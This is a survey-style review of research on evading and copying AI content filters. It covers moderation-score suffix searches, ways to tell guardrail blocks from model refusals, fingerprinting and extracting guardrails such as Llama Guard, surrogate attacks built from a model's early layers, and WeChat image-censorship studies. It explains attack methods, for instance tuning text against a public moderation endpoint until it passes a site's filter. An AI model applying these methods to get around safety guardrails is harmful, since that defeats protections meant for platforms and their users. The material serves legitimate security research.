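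More recent evidence suggests that evasive text doesn't have to look strange. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) tests language models as moderators by having a model rewrite harmful text and revise its approach after comparing the results. When a cooperative model did the rewriting, 73.0% of attempts against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest moderator in the test, succeeded and remained readable. When GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, the rate was only 12.29%, mainly because it refused or wrote something harmless. A check for noise would do little against readable rewrites. But this attack needs a capable model that will write forbidden text, while the suffix search needs only random changes and a score.

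People can still read a harmful post that ends in a noisy suffix, because the text before the suffix is unchanged. In a prompt to a chatbot, the suffix also reaches the language model and might change its answer. Hayase and colleagues tested the classifier by itself, so their success rates do not measure how often a user would get a harmful answer from a chatbot that uses the classifier to screen prompts.

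### Tests of the current model

The model that Hayase and colleagues evaded no longer exists, and nobody appears to have published the same search against its successor. The closest comparison is in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026). The paper repeats an earlier study of how well classifiers detect hate speech written by language models, including hate speech altered to escape detection. The current model resisted such attacks slightly better than text-moderation did.

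A slight improvement is hard to interpret here. Becker and colleagues could not label their 16,524 new texts by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini. In a sample of 900 texts, its labels differed from human ones for 12.4%, and its most common mistake was to label harmless text as hateful. A classifier that correctly let such a text through would appear to have missed hateful text.

Other studies tested the current model with simple tricks that require no search. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026) changed the appearance of harmful text so that people could still read it, and tried this on 13 models and services, including OpenAI's endpoint and Perspective. With one attempt per text, the highest evasion rate across all systems and categories was 83.33%, with people recognising 92% of the altered text. The rate for OpenAI's model may be much lower.

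*Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) found that removing the colour alone got between 4% and 16% of unsafe images past OpenAI's model, depending on the collection. The researchers compared several companies' filters on pornographic images but chose OpenAI's for the larger test because it was easy to access.

There is also indirect evidence that the current scores can still guide a search. Saglam and Kalogerias used them to make the answers of other language models safer. The team's program makes $N$ small random changes $U_i$ to the embeddings $X$ of the words in a prompt, has the model answer each time, and sends the answers to OpenAI's endpoint. If $\Phi(X)$ is the highest score that an answer gets in any category and $\mu$ the size of the changes, the average

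$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

points roughly in the direction in which the score rises. The program then moves the embeddings the opposite way. With labels alone, the numerator would almost always be zero.

On five models, this removed nearly all answers that the endpoint had flagged, usually within two steps. It requires access to the embeddings and aims for harmless answers, so it is not an evasion attack. But the program lowers the score rather than the harm, and the score was also the team's main measure of success. Some answers may therefore have become harder for the classifier to recognise as harmful instead of safer.

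### What developers need the scores for

Suppose a score $p$ is exactly the probability that a message violates the policy. Let $a$ be the cost of blocking a harmless message and $b$ the cost of letting a violation through. Blocking then costs $(1-p)a$ on average and allowing costs $pb$, so a developer should block the message if

$$p>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The operator of a children's game might consider a missed violation nine times as bad as a wrongly blocked message, which gives a threshold of 0.1. A forum for crime writers that considers a wrongful block four times as bad as a missed violation would set its threshold at 0.8. If they had only the flag, both would have to use OpenAI's threshold, which probably suits neither.

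The calculation requires scores that behave like probabilities. OpenAI says in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that the current model's scores come closer to this than its predecessor's. But as with Perspective, a score that is right on average for one collection of texts can be too high for a site with fewer violations. Developers should therefore test a threshold on their own messages, which also requires the scores.

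OpenAI's guide notes that the endpoint can flag a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request if the refusal explains the danger. A developer who blocked every flagged answer would therefore block some refusals. The guide suggests using the scores to decide which messages a person should review, and logging the scores for later audits.

A new model can give the same message a different score, so the guide warns developers that they may have to adjust their thresholds after an upgrade. Those who moved from text-moderation to the current model had to check theirs. OpenAI has since released only one dated version of the current model, so developers' thresholds have probably remained valid for two years, and any suffix found in that time probably still works.

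The rate limits can hinder honest developers more than attackers, because a busy website has to check messages as they arrive, while an attacker can let a search run overnight. In *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that even the highest tier allows too few tokens a minute and that the retired models had higher limits. Another said his company tells customers to put $100 or $200 into their OpenAI accounts before asking for support, so that they reach a higher tier.

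Hiding the scores and thresholds from visitors gives a website that uses the endpoint little protection. A visitor can open an OpenAI account, test variations of a text there until the scores fall below even a strict threshold, and send the website only the final version. The public endpoint then serves as a surrogate for the website's filter, and it is better than any surrogate that earlier attackers trained because it runs the same model. OpenAI could make the search harder by returning only flags, but then a children's game and a site for crime writers would have to use the same threshold.

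## Copying and identifying the guardrails around chatbots

Every answer from OpenAI's moderation endpoint comes from one classifier, but a chatbot's refusal can come from three places. A guardrail may block the prompt before the language model sees it, the model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or a second guardrail may withhold the finished answer. The user often sees much the same apology in all three cases, so anyone who wants to copy or evade a guardrail first has to work out which refusals come from it.

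### Where a refusal comes from

Suppose an input filter blocks a share $g$ of harmful prompts, the model refuses a share $m$ of those that reach it, and an output filter withholds a share $o$ of the answers that remain. The share of harmful prompts that end in a refusal is then

$$R=1-(1-g)(1-m)(1-o).$$

An outsider can measure $R$, but many combinations of $g$, $m$ and $o$ give the same result.

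Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, separated guardrail blocks from model refusals on systems they ran themselves. They put WildGuard, an open guardrail that reads only text, in front of two language models that accept text and images, and sent 100 harmful prompts in each test. They knew the exact sentence WildGuard returned when it blocked a prompt, so they could count those blocks and attribute the other refusals to the model. In one test, WildGuard blocked 28 prompts and the model refused 34 of the remaining 72, so $R$ was 62%. A more cautious model that refused 62 prompts without a guardrail would have looked the same to an outside observer.

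The guardrail's share of the refusals depended almost entirely on what it got to read.

| What WildGuard received | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The request in disguise, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

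The case in the last row cannot occur in a working product, because an operator receives only what the user sends. It arises when the evaluator's software mistakenly gives the guardrail the original request from the test set instead of the disguised version. Zhang and colleagues found the same flaw in the design of four other published test programs. Correcting it can overturn the verdict on a defence. In the most extreme case, a different defence appeared to lower the attack success rate by 63 percentage points, but lowered it by only 3 when tested on what an attacker would actually have sent.

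The case in the first row can easily occur in practice. WildGuard cannot read images, so it let through all 300 image inputs in the test, of which 100 were harmful and 200 harmless. Such a failure can go unnoticed if the model behind the guardrail is cautious, because the model refuses most harmful requests itself. One such model refused 91 of 100 harmful requests in images when paired with a text-only guardrail, which blocked none of them. With a guardrail that reads images, all 100 requests were refused, 99 of them by the guardrail. On a model that readily answers such requests, the attack success rate was 60% without a guardrail, about the same with either of two text-only guardrails, and 2% with the one that reads images. An operator with a text-only guardrail could therefore lose protection against harmful requests in images by replacing a cautious model with a more compliant one.

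The middle row matters most for someone training a surrogate. If they recorded every refusal as a block, 55% to 59% of their "blocked" examples would come from the language model rather than the guardrail. That may not be a problem for someone who only wants an answer from this chatbot, since they have to get past both anyway. But the surrogate would misrepresent the guardrail's policy and become unreliable when the operator changes the model. It also would not show an attacker which of the two defences to work on.

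### Telling a block from a refusal

Some vendors, such as Anthropic, disclose when a refusal comes from a guardrail. When a vendor hides the source, the guardrail may still leave traces. In *Behind the Refusal*, Hackett and Garraghan (2026) looked for these traces in the wording and timing of the answer and in the technical data the server sends with it. A guardrail often returns a fixed sentence, and it may answer sooner because the model has not written anything.

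When both the guardrail and the model would refuse a request, it is hard to tell which one did. The team therefore used malicious-looking prompts that a guardrail was likely to block but a language model was unlikely to refuse, and compared the responses with those to harmless prompts.

*Behind the Refusal* (2026), a summary from Mindgard, Hackett and Garraghan's AI security testing company, gives more details. The team combined nine guardrails, six ways of responding to a blocked prompt and three language models to make 162 test systems. With only 40 prompts per system, 10 of them harmless, the method detected the guardrail every time and produced no false positives.

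Simpler methods did worse. A method that used only the technical data detected 67% of the guardrails, because some ways of blocking leave no trace there. A language model that read the responses detected 86%, but it also reported a guardrail in 33% of the systems that had none. Timing alone was also misleading, because an unprotected model sometimes gives shorter answers to malicious prompts.

The method also recorded the pattern of each guardrail's blocks, which the team then used to sort the responses to 100 new prompts into blocks and model refusals. Hackett and Garraghan report an average F1 score of 98% for this. The F1 score combines precision, here the share of supposed blocks that really were blocks, with recall, the share of real blocks that the method found:

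$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 98% means the method misses one in 50 blocks, and one in 50 of the blocks it reports is really a refusal by the model. That is accurate enough to clean up the training data for a surrogate.

The 162 combinations provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they reuse the same nine guardrails and six response patterns. There were also far fewer systems without a guardrail. If the team used one for each language model, the simpler method's 33% false alarm rate came from a single system, and the new method's absence of false alarms was based on only three. False alarms may therefore be more common on other models. Detection should be reliable for guardrails that return a fixed message, which the method recognises best.

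The prompts also covered different kinds of content, so the method could show roughly what a guardrail detects. According to Mindgard, the results broadly matched the vendors' descriptions of their products. One guardrail, which its vendor describes as a detector of prompt injection (text meant to override the developer's instructions), also reacted weakly to jailbreaks (text meant to make a model break its safety rules). This may not be an error, since the two overlap.

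### Recognising a known guardrail

An outsider who knows that a chatbot has a guardrail may not need to copy it. Many developers use an open guardrail instead of building their own, and anyone can download the same one. The outsider then has to identify which one the developer used.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Peering Behind the Shield*, developed a way to identify which of four guardrails a chatbot uses: WildGuard or one of three generations of Meta's Llama Guard. For each guardrail, they made test prompts that it would wrongly flag as unsafe but that other guardrails and language models would treat as harmless. If a chatbot refuses most of the prompts made for WildGuard, it probably uses WildGuard.

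Adversarial prompts can also make a guardrail block something harmless, rather than pass something harmful as an evader wants. These false positives are especially useful for identifying a guardrail because they differ from one guardrail to another. Two competent guardrails will both block a request for bomb-making instructions, but they are unlikely to wrongly block the same odd variation of a simple question.

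The team started from 50 ordinary questions and used the candidate guardrail's gradients to find text that changed its label. The search penalised text that a separate hate speech detector, standing in for all other safety filters, rated as risky. Both the penalty and the ordinary questions were necessary. Without the penalty, a system protected by WildGuard refused 86% of the prompts made for Llama Guard 3, so the test would have identified the wrong guardrail. Without the ordinary questions, a system protected by the first Llama Guard refused 98% of the prompts made for Llama Guard 3, more than the system that actually used Llama Guard 3.

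To decide whether a candidate is present, Yang and colleagues compare the share of test prompts that the chatbot refuses, $r$, with the share that the candidate itself refuses when they run it directly, $r_t$. Their match score is

$$\text{MS}=\left(\frac{\min(r,r_t)}{r_t}\right)^2,$$

and they conclude that the chatbot uses the candidate if the score exceeds 0.5. If the candidate refuses 49 of the 50 prompts, for example, the chatbot has to refuse at least 35. The score needs no comparison with other systems, so the outsider does not have to collect a set of chatbots with known guardrails first.

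The team built 11 chatbots around Llama 3.1 and another 11 around GPT-4o. In each set, one chatbot had no guardrail and the other ten each had a different guardrail on the input. The method correctly determined whether each chatbot used WildGuard. Accuracy alone is not very informative, because only one chatbot in each set used WildGuard, and always answering "no" would have been right for the other ten. The match scores are more convincing. On the Llama 3.1 chatbots, the score for WildGuard was 1.00 where it was present and at most 0.05 elsewhere.

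An output guardrail is harder to reach because it checks the model's answer instead of the user's prompt. The team got around this by asking the model to repeat the test prompt, which worked as long as the model copied it accurately. The method was again right every time, but by a smaller margin. The prompts made for Llama Guard 2 scored 0.44 on a chatbot that used Llama Guard 3, just below the limit of 0.5. The method also made no mistakes in a further test with 36 combinations of input and output guardrails, including none.

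The test for the first Llama Guard also gave high scores to Aegis, a family of guardrails that Nvidia adapted from it, at 1.00 and 0.81. The team counted these as correct because an adapted guardrail probably retains many of the original's weaknesses. But the scores of 0.81 and 0.44 suggest that if a developer retrained an open guardrail more heavily, the result could be hard to distinguish from a guardrail that is merely similar.

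The method's main limitation is that it can only confirm the use of four specific guardrails. If a chatbot tests negative for all four, it could have no guardrail, a word list, a proprietary classifier or another open guardrail. Yang and colleagues leave out rule-based filters and consider identifying a proprietary guardrail a harder, separate problem. They justify their choice by the popularity of open guardrails: people downloaded Llama Guard 3 more than 335,000 times in March 2025, and one version of Aegis more than a million times. However, downloads are a poor measure of use, since a single company can download the same files repeatedly.

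The conference version, *Peering Behind the Shield* (2026), presents the method as a practical way to identify guardrails in real-world systems. The team tested it on chatbots it had assembled itself, since that was the only way to know which guardrails they used. A commercial product may also limit or ban an account that sends 50 strange prompts in a row.

For an attacker who gets a positive result, identification is better than extraction. The downloaded guardrail makes the same mistakes as the one in the product, apart from any changes the operator has made, and the attacker can compute its gradients. Testing all four candidates on both input and output would take 400 prompts, whereas Hayase and colleagues used 320 classifications per text when they searched for ways past the first Llama Guard. The team that identified the guardrails did not go on to evade them, so the benefit is untested,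 though there is good reason to expect it. The owner of a guardrail could also use identification legitimately, to check whether someone is using it without permission.

### Copying an unknown guardrail

In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) claim that an outsider can copy a company's own guardrail even when it can't be downloaded. They trained surrogates of the guardrails around ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 for less than $85 in query fees and report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92. They posted the paper in November 2025, while it was under review for ICLR, a machine learning conference.

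Each surrogate started as Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, a small open language model that already refuses many harmful requests. The team collected the commercial chatbot's answers to jailbreak or injection prompts and had the surrogate answer the same prompts. The chatbot then graded the surrogate's answers, partly by how closely they resembled what it would have said. The team used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher grades, to bring the surrogate closer to the chatbot. They then picked prompts on which the two still differed, combined or reworded them into new ones, and repeated the cycle. Papernot and colleagues had trained their substitutes in a similar cycle.

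The grading makes it unclear what the surrogate copies. Each grade is a rating of an answer by the chatbot's language model, so it does not show whether a separate guardrail would have blocked the prompt, unless the guardrail blocks the request for a grade. The chatbot's recorded answers may include some guardrail blocks, but the team did not separate these from the model's own refusals. The surrogate is therefore better described as an imitation of how the whole chatbot responds to harmful prompts than as a copy of its guardrail.

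The "rule matching rate" comes from multiple-choice questions about values in nine areas of ethics and philosophy. For surrogates trained on jailbreak prompts, the F1 scores on this test ranged from 0.93 for DeepSeek to 0.95 for ChatGPT. Agreement on such questions is weak evidence of how a guardrail behaves. An evader needs to know which questions the guardrail allows, and two chatbots that agree helping a thief is wrong may still differ on whether a question about picking locks is acceptable.

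The extraction may not have caused the agreement. Companies train their chatbots on similar text and towards similar values, so Llama 3.1 might have given many of the same answers before the team trained it. Yao and colleagues discuss the agreement rate only for the trained surrogates. To find out how much they had extracted, they would have to ask the original Llama 3.1 the same questions.

A second test is closer to what a guardrail does. The team gave the chatbots and the surrogates the same prompts and had other models judge how toxic the answers were. A surrogate that had learned to refuse what its chatbot refuses should get a similar score. The table shows the scores from Llama Guard, where lower is safer.

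| | Jailbreak prompts, chatbot | Jailbreak prompts, surrogate | Injection prompts, chatbot | Injection prompts, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreak prompts, the surrogate of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT, and the surrogate of Qwen3 scored more than five times as high as Qwen3. The surrogates evidently gave harmful answers to many prompts that the originals handled safely. The gap was much smaller on injection prompts.

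The result also depends on the judge. When GPT-4o judged the answers to jailbreak prompts, DeepSeek and its surrogate scored nearly the same (0.45 and 0.48). On injection prompts, ChatGPT's surrogate scored as less toxic than ChatGPT itself (0.47 against 0.53). In the same setting, the team's measure of "learning progress" rose from 0.73 after 120 rounds of training to 1.0 after 600.

A full score on this measure does not mean that the two systems make the same decisions, because their averages can match even when their individual decisions differ. For example, two filters could each block half of all prompts but disagree on every one. Only measuring fidelity prompt by prompt would show whether the systems agree.

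The team does report that the surrogates correctly classified 84% to 90% of prompts as malicious or harmless. Depending on the chatbot and the type of prompt, they missed 15% to 27% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flagged 1% to 6% of the harmless ones. The published figures are consistent with test sets split evenly between malicious and harmless prompts. The commercial chatbots are very unlikely to have refused exactly half the prompts, so the surrogates were almost certainly scored against the labels in the data. The figures therefore measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the chatbots' guardrails. They show that the surrogates are decent filters, but a lightly adapted Llama 3.1 might be expected to do as well without copying a guardrail.

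Surrogates trained on jailbreak prompts reached 80% to 87% accuracy on injection prompts, and vice versa. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the extracted knowledge carries over to other attacks, but Llama 3.1 could equally have had that knowledge from the start.

On ChatGPT, the new method was clearly better than two older extraction methods. With Llama Guard as the judge, it scored 0.201 on jailbreak prompts, while the best older variant scored 0.254 (lower is better). Its advantage on the other chatbots was slight, and on Qwen3 one older variant did a little better, scoring 0.287 to the new method's 0.294. The team's statement that its method consistently achieved the lowest scores is therefore not quite right.

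The surrogates might still be useful to an evader, since Papernot and colleagues succeeded with a rather poor substitute. The obvious test would have been to make adversarial examples on the surrogates and send them to ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen3, but Yao and colleagues did not report doing this. They nevertheless call for stronger defences, such as monitoring for suspicious series of queries.

The low price is believable, because $85 for 600 rounds is about 14 cents a round. But nobody has measured how useful the resulting imitation is for evasion. An attacker would also have to compare the price with the cost of trying prompts on the chatbot until one works.

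### Copying the model's own refusals

The language model can still refuse a prompt that gets past the guardrail. In *Targeting Alignment* (2025, revised February 2026), Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues treated the model's tendency to refuse as a moderation classifier inside it, and tried to extract that classifier.

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which passes an updated embedding of every token to the next. The team found that the embeddings of refused and answered prompts are further apart in some earlier layers than in the last one. The model seems to classify a request as harmful partway through and use the remaining layers for other tasks, such as composing the answer. An attacker might therefore be able to leave out the later layers.

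The surrogate consists of the model's first layers followed by a logistic regression, the simple kind of classifier that Tramèr and colleagues had copied from commercial services. The regression takes the embedding of the prompt's last token from the final layer the team kept and estimates the probability of a refusal. The team trained it in less than a minute on the model's actual decisions, including its mistakes.

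With only the first fifth of the layers, the surrogates predicted whether the model would refuse an ordinary prompt with F1 scores above 0.8. But when the team took adversarial examples that had succeeded against the complete Llama 2 and tried them on the surrogates, the share that also worked exceeded 90% only for surrogates with over half of the layers. A surrogate can therefore agree with its target on ordinary prompts without sharing its weaknesses. The same may be true of the surrogates trained by Yao and colleagues, who tested agreement with the chatbots on ready-made prompts and multiple-choice questions.

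In the main experiment, the team made adversarial examples on the surrogates and sent them to the complete models. Examples made on a surrogate with half of Llama 2's layers had an attack success rate of 70%, compared with 22% when the team attacked Llama 2 directly with the same search method. The surrogate also needed less than half the memory and computing time, taking about six minutes per example instead of 14.

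Attacking a surrogate built from half of a model can reveal the model's weaknesses better than attacking the whole model. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute this to the goal of the search. The usual direct attack tries to make the model begin its answer with a particular sentence of agreement, which is unnecessarily narrow because the model could comply in many other words. The attack on the surrogate only has to change the label from "refuse" to "comply", so more solutions count. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the better goal instead of the smaller model.

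Llama 2 was also an unusually favourable case for the new method. Meta had trained it to be very cautious, and it refused 208 of 500 harmless prompts in one of the team's collections. On two collections of harmful prompts, the direct attack succeeded much more often against the other three models than against Llama 2.

| Model | Direct attack, AdvBench | Direct attack, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 22% | 12% |
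| Gemma | 62% | 67% |
| Granite | 91% | 88% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 94% | 88% |

On Granite and Qwen 2.5, a surrogate could hardly improve the success rate, but it could still save time and memory. All four models have fewer than nine billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether half the layers would be enough for a much larger model.

The team counted an attack as a success if a classifier judged that the model had complied instead of refusing. They did not check whether the answer contained anything harmful, so an attack would have counted towards the 70% even if the model agreed to help and then wrote nonsense. The rate of useful harmful answers may be lower for both the direct attack and the surrogate one.

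The method requires the model's weights because the surrogate is a piece of the model, so outsiders can't apply it to a chatbot that runs only on its owner's servers. Developers can use it directly to test their own models, and attackers can use it on open ones. Someone who runs an open model on their own machine can also leave out any separate guardrail. To attack a hosted chatbot, an outsider would have to make the examples on an open model and hope that they transfer. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest studying how well one model's hidden classifier predicts another model's weaknesses, but they did not test this.

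## WeChat's image filter and evidence of evasion on real platforms

The attacks on guardrails came from researchers, who could run thousands of tests and often had the filter's files. People trying to get a forbidden picture past a social network's filter usually have neither advantage. Two studies of WeChat, the Chinese chat app owned by Tencent, show that outsiders can still learn a lot about its filter by posting pictures and seeing which ones disappear. Studies of spam and phishing suggest that most abusers evade filters with much less knowledge than this.

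### One bit per picture

*(Can’t) Picture This* (2018), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, examines Moments, the part of WeChat where users post pictures and messages for their friends. WeChat hides a forbidden picture from all other accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, but the person who posted it still sees it and gets no notification. The researchers therefore posted from an international account and checked after 60 seconds whether a Chinese account could see the picture.

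Citizen Lab learned only whether each test picture was visible or hidden. It considered methods for estimating a neural network's gradient from outside, but thought they required more information, such as scores for several labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues had already trained substitute models from labels alone, but such methods would have taken far too long here. At one picture a minute, the 108,200 queries that Tramèr and colleagues needed on average to copy a small neural network would take 75 days.

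The team guessed how the filter might work, made a picture that such a filter would miss but a person would recognise, and posted it. If the picture stayed visible, the guess was probably right.

### Text recognition and visual similarity

WeChat turned out to check each picture in two ways. One method reads any text in the picture and looks for forbidden combinations of words. Software that reads text usually begins by converting the picture to shades of grey, with a formula such as

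$$Y=w_r r+w_g g+w_b b,$$

where $r$, $g$ and $b$ are the amounts of red, green and blue in a pixel and the weights add up to 1. Coloured text on a grey background vanishes in this step if both have the same $Y$, although a person can still read it. The team tried three common conversion formulas, each with text in six colours. With one formula, all six pictures stayed visible. With each of the others, only two did. The team then made another 150 pictures with the successful formula, and all of them passed.

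This is strong evidence that WeChat uses that formula or a very similar one. The team had tested an open-source program for reading text and found that even a slight difference in the weights made some of the text reappear. Other tests were less conclusive. WeChat blocked a picture designed to defeat one common method of reducing grey to black and white. This ruled out that method, but WeChat could still be using a more complicated one or none at all.

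Citizen Lab also took 876 word combinations that WeChat blocked in group chats and put them into pictures. WeChat blocked the pictures for only 309 of them, so it evidently keeps a separate list for images. The test could not reveal entries that are only on the image list, because the team had no way of guessing them.

The other method compares the whole picture with a list of forbidden ones. The team mirrored 15 blocked pictures to test whether WeChat used a classifier that recognises subjects, such as a particular dissident. A mirrored picture shows the same people and objects, and Tencent's own commercial classifier gave a mirrored photo of knives as high a confidence score as the original. All 15 mirrored pictures got past WeChat's filter, so it apparently matches particular pictures rather than recognising subjects.

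The researchers could not determine how WeChat measures similarity. It still blocked 11 of the 15 pictures after they inverted the colours, so it does not simply compare the brightness of each pixel. Blurring let pictures through, which suggests that edges matter. An Intel document and an old Tencent patent described possible designs, but neither fitted all the results. Some pictures had passed only because WeChat compresses large files, and the compression altered them enough to prevent a match.

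Evading the filter did not require knowing its exact method. The team had learned which changes to a picture defeat the filter, and published them as ways to get pictures past it. They did this because the filter suppresses political content, such as pictures in memory of Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate who died in 2017. Tencent could also read the report and fix the weaknesses.

### A filter that changes when someone tests it

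Reading text and comparing pictures can take several seconds, which is too slow for a chat. Citizen Lab's *(Can’t) Picture This 2* (2019) found that WeChat avoids this delay by keeping an index of file hashes of forbidden pictures on its servers. If a new picture's hash is in the index, the server blocks the picture at once. If not, the server delivers it and then applies the two slower methods. When either finds a match, the server adds the hash to the index and blocks that file from then on.

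The team noticed this when they changed only a file's metadata, which alters the hash but not the picture. The recipient got the altered file the first time, but not when the team resent it seconds later.

To identify the hash function, the researchers used a known weakness of MD5, an old function for which anyone can produce two different files with the same hash. They made such a pair from a forbidden picture of Liu and their own logo, which took about five hours of computing. After they sent the picture of Liu, WeChat blocked the logo as well. This would be hard to explain if WeChat used any other hash function.

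The discovery undermined a result Citizen Lab had reported after Liu's death, that WeChat blocked fewer pictures in group chats than on Moments. Citizen Lab had sent many of the pictures only once, which put them in the index but didn't show whether WeChat would block them. When the researchers repeated the comparison properly with 111 forbidden pictures, WeChat blocked 107 of them in both places, and 36 in chats between two people.

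Someone who trained a surrogate on this filter's outputs could make the same mistake. Every new file passes the first time, so the surrogate would learn to allow everything. Fidelity, too, is well defined only if the target always gives the same output for the same input.

The index can also be out of date. In May 2019, the team sent a copy of the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks in Beijing in a one-to-one chat, and WeChat still blocked it. But the photograph went through whenever they changed the file's metadata. Tencent had apparently taken the picture off the list of banned pictures but left the old hashes in the index. An outsider who tested only the original file would have concluded that the picture was still banned.

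### Another Tencent service as a stand-in

WeChat banned the accounts that Citizen Lab had used for automated tests. Each new account needed approval from someone whose account was more than six months old and who had approved nobody else in the past month. The number of queries Citizen Lab could send therefore depended on how many people it could find to vouch for new accounts.

The group turned to Qzone, a Tencent blogging service that checks pictures in the same two ways. Qzone replaces a blocked picture with a notice, which a program can detect, and it never banned the test account. The researchers uploaded the pictures from deleted WeChat articles and found 220 that Qzone blocked. Many dealt with the government or recent scandals, but one showed the primatologist Jane Goodall with a young chimpanzee. For many articles, Qzone blocked every picture, including harmless ones, which suggests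 that Tencent adds pictures to its blocklist one article at a time.

The team used Qzone as a surrogate for WeChat, so they didn't have to train one. To test how well it represented WeChat, they randomly selected 30 of the blocked pictures. Qzone still blocked 29 of them, and WeChat Moments blocked 24 of those 29. With so few pictures, the true share of Qzone-blocked pictures that Moments also blocks could be anywhere from about 65% to 92%. If blocks in group chats also count, WeChat blocked 27 of the 29.

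The sample contained only pictures that Qzone blocked, so this measures only how often WeChat blocks those pictures too. A researcher who wants examples of censorship can accept that limit, but an evader needs to know how often WeChat blocks pictures that Qzone allows.

### Altered pornography on Chinese forums

Spammers on other Chinese platforms were using some of the same alterations at about the time of the first WeChat study. For *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) collected 4,042,698 images from the forum Baidu Tieba and the microblogging site Sina Weibo between March and August 2018. Both sites prohibit pornography. Among the images, the team found 4,353 pornographic advertisements altered to escape detection.

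The altered advertisements have to show contact details and keep at least part of the picture enticing, so the team searched for them with a program that relied on these features. It first looked for text or a QR code, then checked each person in the picture separately to reduce the effect of noise elsewhere. In a test with 500 labelled images, it found 85% of the altered advertisements but also flagged 21 of 250 other pictures. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged more than 300,000 of the four million images, so either the test pictures must have been unusually difficult or the team must have removed many errors by hand. The team calls the advertisements "confirmed", which would fit the second explanation.

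The spammers added noise to about half of the images, covered part of the picture in a third, rotated a quarter and blurred a fifth. Less often, they changed the colours, laid a texture over the picture or made it partly transparent. They combined at least three kinds of alteration in 816 images. Viewers can easily see these alterations, which spammers have no reason to hide, whereas researchers usually try to make adversarial examples that look unchanged.

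Yuan and colleagues ran the images through four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. Each detector caught between 28% and 40% of the images, and 35.6% evaded all four. The team could collect only images that the sites had not yet removed, and kept only those that had evaded at least one detector. The figures are therefore not attack success rates, because they leave out an unknown number of altered images that failed completely.

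The spammers could tolerate failures. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts that had posted such images. The largest campaign used 1,314 accounts and 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were versions of the same picture. Anyone who posts that many versions and watches which ones survive is using the filter's decisions to find images that get past it, although it is unclear whether these spammers kept track.

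Yahoo had already published its detector, so the spammers could have computed gradients on it without sending any queries. Yuan and colleagues checked the images they had found for signs of this, namely pictures that evaded all four detectors with hardly any visible change, but there were none. To test whether their program could spot such pictures, they ran it on 200 adversarial examples they had made against Yahoo's detector, and it found 196. They concluded that the spammers probably relied on a fixed set of tricks. But they looked only for nearly invisible changes, so they would have missed a spammer who used gradients and left visible noise.

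The study covers two Chinese sites, where about one image in 900 was an altered advertisement. In a smaller check on Twitter, the team found 6 among 80,000 images, or about one in 13,000. They attribute the difference to stricter enforcement in China, which gives spammers more reason to disguise their pictures.

### Coded words

The spammers disguised words as well as bodies, replacing a sensitive term in more than 200 images with a nickname, an emoji or similar-sounding characters. For example, they called the messaging service QQ "penguin", after its logo.

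People can learn this kind of evasion from one another without any model. When a post disappears, its author tries another word, and if the new post stays up, others copy the word. On WeChat, authors always see their own posts, so they find out that a post was blocked only from friends who did not receive it. A gradient can help identify which word to change, but it does not provide a nickname that readers will understand.

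Since many readers have to know the code, the platform's employees can learn it too. Citizen Lab found rude homonyms of President Xi Jinping's name on WeChat's list for images, along with an entry that combines Winnie-the-Pooh, to whom people compare Xi, with the word "leader". WeChat blocks a picture only if it contains every part of such an entry, so it can block the joke without blocking every mention of Winnie-the-Pooh. Citizen Lab also took 258 combinations about Xi that WeChat blocked as text in group chats and put them into pictures. WeChat blocked only 101 of them. Users could therefore get around many of the text blocks by sending a picture of the words, at least until Tencent updated the list for images.

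### Whether attackers compute gradients

At a July 2022 seminar on machine learning security, several industry participants said that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether this was true in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. They first looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

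*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also uses data that a security company provided from its phishing detector, a deep-learning model that judges whether a website is fraudulent. In July 2022, the model was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to review. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small number of the rest and found tricks that attackers have used for decades. They posted screenshots of 100 evasive pages on the paper's website.

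This sample has a gap similar to the one in the pornography study. It contains pages on which the detector had low confidence, so an effective page made with gradients would have been confidently classified as harmless and never reached the experts.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 competition to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The slower method may well be more expensive for a criminal, even though it uses about half as many queries. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences, and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted the attacker's working time.

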